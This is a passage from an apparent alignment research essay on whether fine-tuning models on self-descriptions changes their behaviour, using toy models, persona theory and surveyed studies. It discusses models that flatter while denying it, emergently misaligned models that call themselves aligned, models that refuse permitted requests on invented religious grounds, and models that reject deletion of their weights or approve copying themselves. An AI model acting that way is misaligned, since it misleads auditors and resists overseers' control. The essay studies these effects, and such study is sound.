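If training continues on the description until "No" reaches 0.9, the weights become (2.20, 0). With c = 0.8, the probability of criticism is then 0.85, although the data contain no poems. The loss on these data depends only on the first weight, so it would be just as low with a second weight that made the model praise every poem. Gradient descent never moves the second weight, because the description has nothing in that feature. It therefore ends at the shortest weight vector that gives "No" a probability of 0.9. This is a simple example of the strong form of the reply, since the training procedure produces a model that criticizes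 poems even though the loss doesn't favor it over one that praises them.

Now we train on demonstrations for both prompts, keeping c = 0.8 and using either matching targets ("No" and criticism) or opposite targets ("No" and praise). Two weights are enough to fit either dataset to any level of confidence, but fitting the opposite targets takes larger weights and more training.

| | "No" and criticism | "No" and praise |
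|---|---|---|
| Probability of each target after one step | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Weights when each target has probability 0.9 | (2.20, 0.73) | (2.20, −6.59) |
| Length of those weights | 2.32 | 6.95 |
| Best probability for both targets if the length may not exceed 2.32 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

When the overlap c is 0.8, the weight vector for opposite answers is three times as long as the one for matching answers at equal confidence. The ratio is √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), which is 1 when the overlap is zero and grows without limit as the two prompts become indistinguishable. The second weight has to be large because it multiplies the only feature that separates the poem from the question, and it must cancel the first weight's push towards criticism. In the limit of small steps, training on opposite targets takes (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as long to reach the same confidence, or nine times as long for c = 0.8.

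Overlap and a preference for small weights together set a default. The preference can come from weight decay or from early stopping, since gradient descent started from zero reaches solutions with small weights first. The default decides the outcome when the data contain little or nothing about the poem, but enough contrary demonstrations override it. A developer who trains on thousands of flattering reviews and a few denials should expect a model that flatters users and denies it, because fitting both lowers the loss and the network has enough capacity to do so.

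The sign of c determines whether the default favours consistency. With c = −0.8, the same calculations show that the default favours a model that flatters but denies it, and the honest critic needs weights three times as long.

Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model rather than from zero, so it favours small changes to what the model already does. Suppose c = 0.8 again, and the starting weights are (0, −3.66). The model answers "No" to the flattery question half the time and criticises the poem only 10% of the time. Training on the description until "No" reaches 90% raises the probability of criticism to 39%. An experimenter who measured only this increase would report strong coupling. But the model still flatters more often than not while denying that it does, so an auditor who relied on the denial would be misled.

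### Whether overlap follows meaning

We choose the overlap c in the logistic model, but pretraining determines it in a language model. The reply from shared parameters works only if that overlap reflects what a description means. Otherwise, the coupling will be strong between prompts that look alike and weak between prompts where one implies the other but looks different.

The refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues gives some reason for concern. The models treated a request to kill a Python process as closely related to harmful requests, with which it shares vocabulary but not purpose. The flattery question and the weak poem are the opposite case, because they share almost no words and are connected only by what the question is about.

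Overlap can also depend on output format. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles by listing the positions of nine shuffled pieces. After 200 steps of SFT on bare answers, it solved 53% of new puzzles, up from none. But its accuracy on RefCOCO, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, fell from 88.8% to 6.1%. Performance fell most on tasks whose output format resembles that of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues also measured a much larger kernel between the model's earlier tasks and the bare-answer data than between those tasks and data that included reasoning. After 2,670 steps on correct solutions that the model had generated itself during reinforcement learning, it solved 70% of new puzzles and still scored 84.6% on RefCOCO.

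Jigsaw training had an enormous influence on object recognition through the shared parameters, even though nothing about jigsaws implies that a model should stop recognising objects. The experiment also shows that the wording of the targets greatly affects the overlap. A bare "No" and a considered paragraph on why the assistant avoids flattery might therefore affect reviews quite differently, even though they make the same claim.

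Researchers can test whether training on one statement changes a model's predictions about logically related ones by fine-tuning on that statement alone and checking what else changes, as *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) recommends. The best-known result of this kind is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models failed to answer correctly, and they gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The statement and its reversal involve the same names, relation and network, so shared meaning was not enough here for training on one to make the other more likely.

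When Berglund and colleagues put the original statement in the prompt, the models could answer the reversed question, so they did not lack the necessary logic. The failure came from how training on the statement changed the parameters.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the "Reversal Curse" via Training Dynamics*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain how this can happen by analysing gradient descent in two simple models, one of which is bilinear. In a bilinear model, each token has a vector, and a single matrix W of weights produces every prediction. If a and b are the vectors of two names, the logit for b after a is bᵀWa, and the logit for a after b is aᵀWb. Both logits use every entry of W, so the two predictions share all their weights.

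The gradient of the first logit with respect to W is the matrix baᵀ, and the gradient of the second is abᵀ. Multiplying their matching entries and summing gives (a · b)², the square of the overlap between the two vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and their overlap is 0.1, the kernel between the two directions is 0.01, while each direction has a kernel of 1 with itself. A training step that teaches the model to predict b after a therefore has about a hundredth as much effect on predicting a after b. Zhu and colleagues also find, for one-layer transformers under certain assumptions, that strengthening the link from A to B need not strengthen the link from B to A.

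The result shows that shared parameters and a logical connection don't together guarantee coupling. It doesn't show that training on self-descriptions has no effect on behaviour. To answer the reversed question, a model has to produce one particular name out of a huge number of possibilities, which it has never learned to do in response to that prompt. But a model can already write both harsh and kind reviews, so training on "No" only has to shift the balance between them, and a modest overlap with the right sign could do that.

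The failure also has limits. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) compared what models can infer from facts in the prompt with what they can infer after fine-tuning on the same facts. Models generally made more flexible inferences, including reversals, when the facts were in the prompt. But fine-tuning could also generalise to reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Performance after fine-tuning improved further when the training data included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in context.

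For flattery, the equivalent would be to give a model the statement that it doesn't flatter users, have it write out how it should therefore respond to a weak poem, and then train it on the result. The consistency would then come from the data, as the original argument says it must if the network doesn't provide it. Alternatively, with a larger structure of knowledge, training on the denial alone might be enough. Pretraining text may already contain such a structure, because it includes many characters who mostly act as they say they do.

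## The reply from pretraining data and learned characters

Pretraining text, such as books, interviews and web forums, often describes a person and reports what that person does in the same document. A novelist introduces a critic who despises flattery and then shows her criticizing a manuscript harshly. A forum user says he never sugar-coats things, and his later comments are blunt. A model can lower its loss on such documents by using the description to predict the action, as it can with the response that opened "I'm a blunt critic". SFT loses that link when it puts the description and the action in separate pairs.

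This reply requires only a correlation between what people say about themselves and how they act, so it allows for the many liars in text. If people who say they don't flatter criticise weak work more often than people in general, a good predictor will learn that. An efficient way to learn it is to represent the kind of person who is speaking and predict both what they say and what they do from that. Fine-tuning then has little to add to the link between words and actions. Training on "No" as the answer to the flattery question makes the model more likely to write as a character who would give that answer, and so to review poems as that character would. This would also explain why the overlap between the flattery question and the poem should have the right sign, which shared parameters alone do not explain.

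A measurement in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) fits this picture. The researchers took text written in character for three roles and recorded the probability a model assigned to each token. The opening tokens were much less probable with a generic prompt than with one that described the role, but the gap shrank over several dozen tokens. The researchers suggest, speculatively, that the model updates an implicit guess about who is writing. The model could also have picked up a vocabulary and a tone without representing a character.

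Inferring a character from the prompt is also different from changing the character a model writes by default. The models in the reversal-curse experiments could draw an inference from a fact in the prompt but failed to draw it after training on that fact. The reply therefore needs a claim about fine-tuning as well as one about pretraining.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues make that claim in the persona selection model, which they published on Anthropic's alignment blog and describe as a statement of ideas others had already discussed. Under this model, pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, the character whose lines the network writes when a user talks to it. The Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training, which includes SFT, updates this distribution. Each training pair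 is evidence that shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would give the target response and away from those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

The main evidence Marks and colleagues cite is that training can change behavior far beyond what the training data covers. In a result called emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On the persona account, someone who slips vulnerabilities into a user's program is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act as a character of that kind.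 If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, writing it no longer implies malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear. The target responses are essentially the same in both cases, so their content alone cannot explain the difference. Marks and colleagues also cite a test of whether descriptions can shape actions, which is the direction that matters for self-descriptions. A model trained only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German did so when told to respond as Pangolin.

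They find further evidence inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) identified an internal feature of GPT-4o that is more active in its misaligned versions, and they could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour by adjusting it. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for sycophancy that are active on passages where people flatter each other, and adding these features to a model's activations made the Assistant sycophantic. These findings connect the Assistant's behaviour to human characters. The reply also depends on a separate claim, that the same features affect what the Assistant says about its own sycophancy. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how much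 carries over.

### A candid persona and a smooth one

The simplest mathematical version treats the model as a weighted mixture of personas:

p(action | data) = sum over personas of p(action | persona) × p(persona | data)

The first factor is how often a persona acts this way, and the second is that persona's weight after training. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the persona's weight before training times the probability that the persona would have produced the training targets.

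Suppose two personas start with equal weights. The candid persona says "I don't flatter" with probability 0.9 and criticises a weak poem with probability 0.9. For the smooth persona, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) Before training, the probability of criticism is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

Training on one statement of "I don't flatter" changes the candid persona's share to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the smooth persona's to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Dividing each by their total of 0.75 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of criticism is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, although the data contain no poem.

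| Training data | Weight of the candid persona | Probability of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One denial | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Five denials | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Five denials and one praised poem | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Each denial multiplies the odds in favour of the candid persona by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. One demonstration of praise multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8, which slightly more than cancels five denials.

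The denials are weak evidence because the smooth persona makes them too. If it denied flattery as often as the candid persona does, any number of denials would leave the probability of criticism at 0.55. If it denied flattery only 10% of the time, a single denial would raise that probability to 0.83, which is higher than it gets after five denials in the table. A developer who wants to change behaviour by training on self-descriptions should therefore choose statements that an insincere character would avoid. "If your poem is dull, I'll say so in my first sentence" is probably better than "I don't flatter", because a flatterer has more reason to avoid it.

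Training a model to deny some things could make it less candid. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant that is warm in most conversations but whose developer has trained it to deny having emotions. Most people would suspect a person like that of hiding something, and Marks and colleagues predict that such training pushes the Assistant towards a character who conceals things. For the same reason, they would rather keep a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) private by training an assistant to say that it can't disclose the prompt than by training it to lie that it has none.

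### How this fits the argument about the loss

Write w for the weight of the candid persona, s for the probability of a denial and c for the probability of criticism. In the example,

s = 0.6 + 0.3w and c = 0.2 + 0.7w

The SFT loss on a denial is still −log s, which doesn't contain c, but s and c both depend on w. If training can change only w, the probability of criticism rises by 0.07 for every 0.03 rise in the probability of a denial.

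The coupling therefore comes from the prior, meaning the personas that pretraining has made available and their starting weights. The gradient kernel from the previous section also comes from the prior. In this example, the kernel has the same sign as 0.3 × 0.7, the product of the two slopes. If flatterers denied flattery more often than candid people do, the first slope would be negative, and training on denials would make praise more likely.

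One can therefore accept the argument about the loss and still expect fine-tuning to produce some consistency. The disagreement is over what to expect from outputs that the data leave open. If a dataset contains denials but no poems, the persona selection model predicts that the reviews will become more critical, to the extent that denials distinguish candid characters from smooth ones. This prediction does not follow from the form of the loss.

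### The hypocrite

A persona in the mixture need not be sincere. Fiction and gossip often describe people who flatter others but deny it. We can add a hypocrite who denies flattery with probability 0.9 and criticises weak poems with probability 0.1. We give this persona a starting weight of 0.02 and the other two 0.49 each.

Suppose the developer's dataset combines denials with an equal number of examples of praise for poems. The hypocrite would produce one denial and one piece of praise with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the smooth persona and 0.09 for the candid one. After seven examples of each kind, the hypocrite outweighs the smooth persona. After ten, its weight is 0.88, and the model denies flattery with probability 0.87, up from 0.75, and criticises weak poems with probability 0.11, down from 0.54.

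The denials are the main reason the hypocrite is selected. Ten praised poems without denials would have left its weight at 0.12, and the smooth persona, which admits to flattery 40% of the time, would have dominated. When the demonstrations are flattering, adding denials of flattery to the dataset makes the model's account of itself less reliable.

A model that fit these data perfectly would show the same mismatch without any personas, since SFT trains a model to reproduce whatever targets it is given. The persona account adds a prediction about prompts outside the dataset. If the character that best fits the data is a hypocrite about poems, the model may also praise bad business plans while denying that it does so, or give false accounts of itself on other subjects.

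Some fine-tuned models do resemble hypocrites, in that they identify as aligned but give harmful responses. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets of harmful responses. They then showed each trained model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice picked the misaligned system in 96–100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always picked the aligned one. The researchers also sampled ten responses to each test question and counted only the most harmful. By this measure, the insecure code, security and legal models still gave harmful responses to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions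 respectively, compared with 87–93% for the other three models.

The worked example differs somewhat, because its training data consisted of harmful advice and code without accompanying denials. Training may have selected a deceptive character, or it may have changed the model's behaviour and left most of its earlier self-description in place. Weckauff and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because a preliminary analysis found that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. But they found this in every model, including those whose descriptions matched their behaviour, so it cannot by itself explain why the two groups differ. The separation was also incomplete. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the second group's self-ratings were between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. *Emergently Misaligned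 Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports other experiments in which self-assessments closely followed behaviour as models became misaligned and were then realigned.

Personas can explain both outcomes after the fact, which is a problem for the theory, because a malicious character might admit to malice or lie about it. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues makes a similar complaint about emergent misalignment. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if the trained models had stayed benign, supporters could have counted that as a success too. One of the post's authors replies that the training data look far worse than careless. He estimates that about a sixth of the examples add an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He adds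 that malicious characters can be rare and still gain weight, because what matters is whether malice becomes more common than it was before training.

That is correct as a point about Bayes' rule. If a persona with a starting weight of 0.001 is 20 times as likely as the others to write a given piece of code, one example raises its weight to about 0.02. But this doesn't provide the advance predictions the commenter asked for. Predicting the effect of training on "I don't flatter" requires knowing roughly how often insincere characters say it, and nobody can estimate that from a pretrained network with any confidence.

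### Habits that belong to no persona

The mixture formula assumes that fine-tuning changes only the weights of the personas, but SFT can change any parameter in the network. With only the candid and smooth personas available, the mixture's lowest possible loss on a denial and a praised poem is −log 0.6 − log 0.8 = 0.734, with all the weight on the smooth persona. A network that learned to give each target a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.211. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss further than reweighting allows, either by altering a persona or by learning responses that belong to none.

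The simplest such response is a memorised "No". Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 for every denial, however many came before, but under SFT the gradient nearly vanishes once the model gives "No" a probability of 0.99. If the network can reach that probability by associating the word directly with the question, further training does little to make the Assistant more candid. A thousand copies of the denial might then have less effect on its candour than the five in the table.

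Marks and colleagues describe what seems to be a similar habit. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model was trying and failing to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, an explanation consistent with their theory. But if such a habit extends to questions about flattery, the answer "No" would not be evidence about whether the model's reviews are flattering.

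They also reject the strict view that fine-tuning only conditions a text predictor on new evidence, calling it somewhat too strong for the data. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. When heads meant the preferred task, the model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure predictor should not favour heads, because the Assistant's preferences don't affect a user's coin. Other researchers have found internal features that exist only after post-training, some of them related to refusals and to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total.

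Fine-tuning can also change how the personas themselves behave. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models from four families to answer a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, ten times per question. They measured the stability of the answers as the inverse of the standard deviation across repetitions. After training on insecure code, stability fell by 75% on average. After training on secure code, which should not favour a malicious character, it still fell by 60%, meaning the standard deviation became two and a half times as large. Answers that varied after secure training mostly moved by one point on the six-point scale, while insecure training more often produced larger jumps. Costa and Vicente take this as evidence that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play characters as well as changing which character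 the Assistant resembles. They tested characters assigned in the prompt, so the Assistant itself may be more stable.

Many traits can also change together without a change of character. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks 265 values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, through its stages of training. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell again during preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. A simple change in willingness to refuse could account for much of this pattern, though it looks like one persona replacing another. In many of the models tested, the ranking of values was strongly correlated with how often expressing a value meant refusing a request. Changes in values were still correlated with this factor, though less strongly, on a new test designed to exclude refusals. The researchers call their attempt to predict the changes from the training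 data somewhat inconclusive.

A model can be inconsistent even if every persona in it is sincere, because the weight each persona gets may depend on the prompt. Marks and colleagues give an example with two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer wants an assistant that is generally knowledgeable but denies knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn a version of Alice who lies, or write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows. Similarly, a network could answer questions about flattery as a candid persona and review poems as a flattering one. Training on denials of flattery might then make the answers more candid without ever affecting the reviews. The persona selection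 model allows for this, since it doesn't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in every context.

### Text about AI systems

The reply relies mostly on text about people, but the Assistant is an AI, and human self-descriptions can be false when an AI borrows them. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper who promised this would then do it, but the model couldn't because it had no body.

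Text about AI systems may link claims and conduct differently. In fiction, a machine's assurances are often a sign of trouble. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, vouches for its own reliability before killing most of the crew. Nonfiction includes both product pages that call an assistant honest and complaints from users that it flatters them. If candid and flattering assistants are equally likely to deny flattering users, the denial is no evidence of which kind is speaking. If the flattering ones deny it slightly more often, say with probability 0.95 against 0.9, each denial lowers the odds that the speaker is candid by about 5%.

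Marks and colleagues see this as a reason to add stories and other descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that including more descriptions of benign AI behaviour in pretraining made the finished assistant behave more benignly, and that more descriptions of malign behaviour had the opposite effect. For self-descriptions, the equivalent would be text in which AI systems describe their habits accurately and then act as they described. Information about earlier assistants is already entering the pretraining data of later ones, so the link between an assistant's denials and its reviews could grow stronger or weaker from one generation to the next, even if developers fine-tune every generation on the same pairs.

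## Does training on self-descriptions change what a model does?

Suppose a developer trains a model on statements of its values but on no examples of it acting on them. If SFT fits statements and actions separately, the model's actions shouldn't change. If the two are coupled, through shared features or through characters who mostly act as they talk, its actions should move towards what the statements imply. Either outcome is compatible with the weaker version of the argument about the loss, which is that a low loss doesn't guarantee agreement between statements and actions.

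To tell these predictions apart, an experiment has to measure an act, but it can easily measure another self-description by mistake. A model trained to answer "I don't flatter" might also predict, when asked, that it would criticise a weak poem. The training would then have changed a second self-description, but the model could still praise the next weak poem it received. Below, a response counts as an act if it does, or declines to do, what the description is about, as a review or a refusal does.

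### From Catholic opinions to refusals

1a3orn tested whether a model that learns to voice moral opinions will refuse requests that go against them. 1a3orn chose Catholic ethics, which ordinary assistants don't enforce, and fine-tuned a Mistral base model with 12 billion parameters. Murder would have been a poor subject because pretraining text includes transcripts of chatbots refusing to help with murder or bombs, so a base model can learn those refusals without any moral training.

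The training set had 6,000 pairs. Ordinary questions with helpful answers made up 45%, and another 45% had the model speak as a Catholic on subjects such as baptism, abortion and underrated 13th-century thinkers. The last 10% were refusals for non-moral reasons, such as a prompt that was gibberish, needed live information, or asked for the capital of Venus. None of the Catholic responses refused anything, and 1a3orn read the roughly 320 refusals to check that none appealed to right and wrong. Many of the Catholic responses assert a doctrine without using the word "I", but they still express what the speaker values, so they can serve as examples of self-description.

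The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that a Catholic might object to, such as a request for help with an essay on how contraception has improved the world. It refused 8% of 40 requests that 1a3orn meant to be unrelated to Catholicism, though one of those asked for a defence of communism, which the Church teaches against. These refusals are actions, since the user doesn't get the essay. When it refused the request about communism, the model called itself a "Catholic AI". That phrase doesn't appear in the training data, where the model mostly called itself an AI in the non-moral refusals, so it seems to have combined the two kinds of example.

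The test sets are small. If 80% means 32 requests out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%, and for 3 refusals out of 40 it runs from about 3% to 20%. Chance in the selection of requests therefore can't explain the gap, though these intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Another language model classified the responses. 1a3orn doesn't consider language models particularly reliable as judges, but found that the figure matched the impression from reading examples.

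### The means to refuse

1a3orn then left out the non-moral refusals and trained on equal amounts of ordinary answers and Catholic opinions. This model refused only 17% of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. When a user asked for three reasons why abortion is good, it replied that abortion is not good, listed arguments that pro-choice advocates make, and ended by saying that abortion is always wrong. The judge counted this as doing what the user asked.

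The Catholic opinions may have had as much influence in the second model as in the first, despite the drop from 80% to 17%. The same increase in the odds of refusing raises the refusal rate much less in a model that almost never refuses than in one that sometimes does. Suppose the opinions multiply the odds of refusing an objectionable request by 55 in both models. A model that would otherwise refuse 8% of such requests, which is the first model's rate on unrelated ones, would then refuse 83%, while a model that would otherwise refuse 0.4% would refuse 18%. (The factor of 55 and the 0.4% are invented, but the resulting rates are close to the measured ones.)

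1a3orn explains the result in terms of personas. A character who tries to answer even gibberish is abnormally compliant, and so is unlikely to let moral objections stop it. On either account, training on denials of flattery should have more effect on a model that already criticises some poems than on one that praises everything. A developer who saw no effect in the second model might wrongly conclude that the denials had no influence on its behaviour.

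### Other sources of the behaviour

The fine-tuning data contained no moral refusals, but Catholics who refuse to do things on principle are common in pretraining text, so the model could have learned the link between the opinions and the refusals there. That would support the reply from pretraining data, but it wouldn't show whether a model can work out for itself what a set of values forbids.

1a3orn therefore invented a religion, Gramenism, whose god is the Eternal Blade of grass and whose followers consider monoculture a sin. They avoid single-grain bread and lawns with one kind of grass. The model learned about Gramenism only from fine-tuning, on about 12,000 pairs in the same proportions as before. The trained model refused about 60% of requests that went against the religion.

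Some of these refusals are better evidence than others. In two of the three that 1a3orn quotes, the model declined to explain why Gramenism is dumb, but an assistant might decline to mock a religion without sharing its beliefs. In the third, the model declined to help plant a single-species lawn. An ordinary assistant would have no reason to refuse that, so the refusal probably depended on what the model had learned about the religion. However, the model's only explanation was a stock phrase about harmful or misleading information.

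Some of the failures also occurred because the model had learned the doctrine poorly. When asked for a single-grain bread recipe, it gave one and praised the bread for honouring the divine unity of one grain. This action was consistent with the model's incorrect belief about the religion.

1a3orn doesn't report results for a control model in either experiment, trained only on the ordinary answers and the non-moral refusals. Such a model might also refuse some of the objectionable requests, and its refusal rate would have to be subtracted from the 80% or 60% to find the effect of the religious statements. The Catholic model's low refusal rate on unrelated requests shows that it didn't refuse indiscriminately, but those requests were also less controversial.

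Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for leakage more thoroughly in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions written from one of six beliefs about the self, including being incapable and being capable. The reactions rarely stated the belief, and words naming it occurred in at most 1.2% of them.

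The researchers then gave three of the models multiple-choice factual questions with "I don't know" as an added option. Without that option, the incapable and capable versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. With it, on questions that both could answer, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. The phrase's presence in the training data can't explain this, because it occurred in 4 of the 343 training replies for the incapable belief and in 5 of those for the worthless belief, which had a smaller effect on the same test. The ratio compares two trained versions, so it alone doesn't show whether one became more hesitant or the other less.

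Withholding a known answer is an act, although Wu and colleagues measured it from the probability the models gave each option rather than from written replies. Before running each task, they specified which pair of beliefs should affect it most. Two of these predictions held in all five sets of trained models. One was about "I don't know", and the other was that models trained on worthlessness would be less likely to state a need of their own. Others failed. The unlovable and lovable versions showed no clear difference in behaviour, and conformity to a user's wrong answer didn't change for any belief.

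### Choices with nothing at stake

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, took more care than the other researchers to keep preferences out of the training data. They trained five open models on answers to questions about what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" referred to the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. Each version used 1,200 short dialogues, and a separate model reviewed them all to check that none stated or implied a desire, an intention, an action or a value judgment.

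The researchers then described an operator who proposed to replace the model's weights and delete the old ones, or to end some other part of its deployment, and asked for its approval. Each version was more likely than the original models to reject the change that would end whatever it had learned to call itself. The increase was 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other changes mostly fell, so the training hadn't simply made the models more resistant to change in general.

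Another scenario makes it harder to attribute these answers to word association. The operator now proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand over its work. When an identical deployment would take over, the version that identified with its weights approved 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. When an unrelated model would take over, it approved 18% of the time, compared with 58% for the original models. This pattern fits what the version had learned about itself, since its weights survive only if an identical deployment takes over.

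However, no parameters were deleted in either case. The models chose among options in a hypothetical situation, and Hao and Ho state that none of them acted in a real environment or had access to tools or its own weights. The experiment therefore shows transfer from one kind of statement to another. A version that says it would reject the deletion of its weights may or may not interfere when it has access to the server that holds them. The same limit applies to Hao and Ho's finding that approval of a proposal to copy the current deployment rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% in the four versions whose "self" could exist in several places at once. Typing "decline" could count as an act if an operator treated it as binding, but this experiment had no surrounding system in which the answer would take effect.

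The training data also came close to the tested answers. The weights version was trained on the claim that it ends when its parameters no longer exist anywhere, and the scenario proposed to delete them. The model only had to add that it would rather not end. That preference was not in the fine-tuning data, so it must have come from earlier training, perhaps from the many characters in pretraining text who try to stay alive. The baseline is also unreliable for one of the five models. The original gpt-oss-120b usually declined to answer questions about its own deployment and reached a decision on the parameter change in only 9 of 64 samples. All versions came from a single training seed.

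### Ratings, verdicts and moves in a game

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained on self-descriptions that each consisted of a single number. The prompt gave a first-person statement, for example that the speaker likes to aim high and works hard to get there, and asked the model to rate, from 1 to 6, how much the statement motivates its actions.

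The statements covered ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including achievement, security and conformity. For each value, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model, setting the target rating to 1 for that value's statements and keeping the model's original ratings for the other nine values. They also trained a control copy on the same prompts with all the original ratings, to separate the effect of the changed ratings from the effect of training on surveys at all.

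Ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points in the three models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B) on statements held back from training. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the poster had refused to lend a friend a large sum because it might put him back into financial difficulty. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the poster.

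They scored the shift by adding the change in probability for the expected verdict, subtracting the change for the opposite verdict and adding half the change for the neutral one. The average shifts were 5.08% for Falcon, 10.58% for Llama and 18.50% for Qwen. Moving one percentage point of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one raises the score by two, so even Qwen's average is equivalent to a direct move of only about nine points. The shifts varied greatly by value. For security in Qwen, the shift was 60.66%, equivalent to a direct move of about 30 points.

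For conformity, the training did not carry over to verdicts in any of the three models. Their ratings of conformity fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but their verdicts shifted slightly toward it, by 2.4% to 3.6%. For power, the training clearly carried over only in Llama.

Nie and colleagues traced part of the failure to wording. Three-quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth contained action words such as "choose" or "support". When they had GPT-4o rewrite these statements in more active terms, the shift became positive in every model, ranging from 2.0% to 3.6%. Rewriting statements about three other values in less active terms had the reverse effect. For universalism in Qwen, the shift fell from 14.55% to −11.76%.

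GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the value and its meaning, but some of its rewrites changed what the speaker claimed. For example, it turned "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" into a remark that clear personal goals are important for maintaining motivation, which replaces a description of something the speaker does with an opinion about goals. Descriptions of conduct may simply transfer better than descriptions of what matters. In the flattery example, that would favour training on "I point out the weakest stanza first" over "Candour is important to me".

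A verdict on a stranger's dispute is partly an act, because giving it is the task the user set. It is also a statement of opinion about someone else's conduct, chosen from three fixed labels. The researchers tested action more directly with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which a model chooses a move at each turn and its choices affect what happens next. Training the models to rate achievement low reduced the game score in all three, by 7.3 points in Qwen, 3.1 in Llama and 9.6 in Falcon, even though the prompt told them to maximise their points. Training them to rate power low had no consistent effect. Qwen's score rose while the other two fell, and Llama's total on the benchmark's measures of power went up.

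The result for achievement might reflect a learned tendency to answer with a particular number rather than the model's values. Both the survey and the game require a single integer as a response. A model that had learned to reply "1" to prompts about achievement might also choose move 1 more often in a game whose prompt lists target achievements, and play badly as a result. An experiment that labelled the moves with words instead of numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

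### What each position can claim

| Study | Outcome | Was it an act? | How the behaviour could have leaked in | Where the means to act came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn | Refusals in written replies | Yes | Refusals in pretraining text | Non-moral refusals in the training data |
| Wu and colleagues | Probability of "I don't know" | Yes, but without a written reply | A few similar phrases in the training data | An option in the question |
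| Nie and colleagues | Verdicts and game moves | Partly for verdicts; yes for moves, within a game | Ratings and moves are both single numbers | Options in the prompt |
| Hao and Ho | Choices in hypothetical scenarios | No | Training data say when the "self" ends | Options in the prompt |

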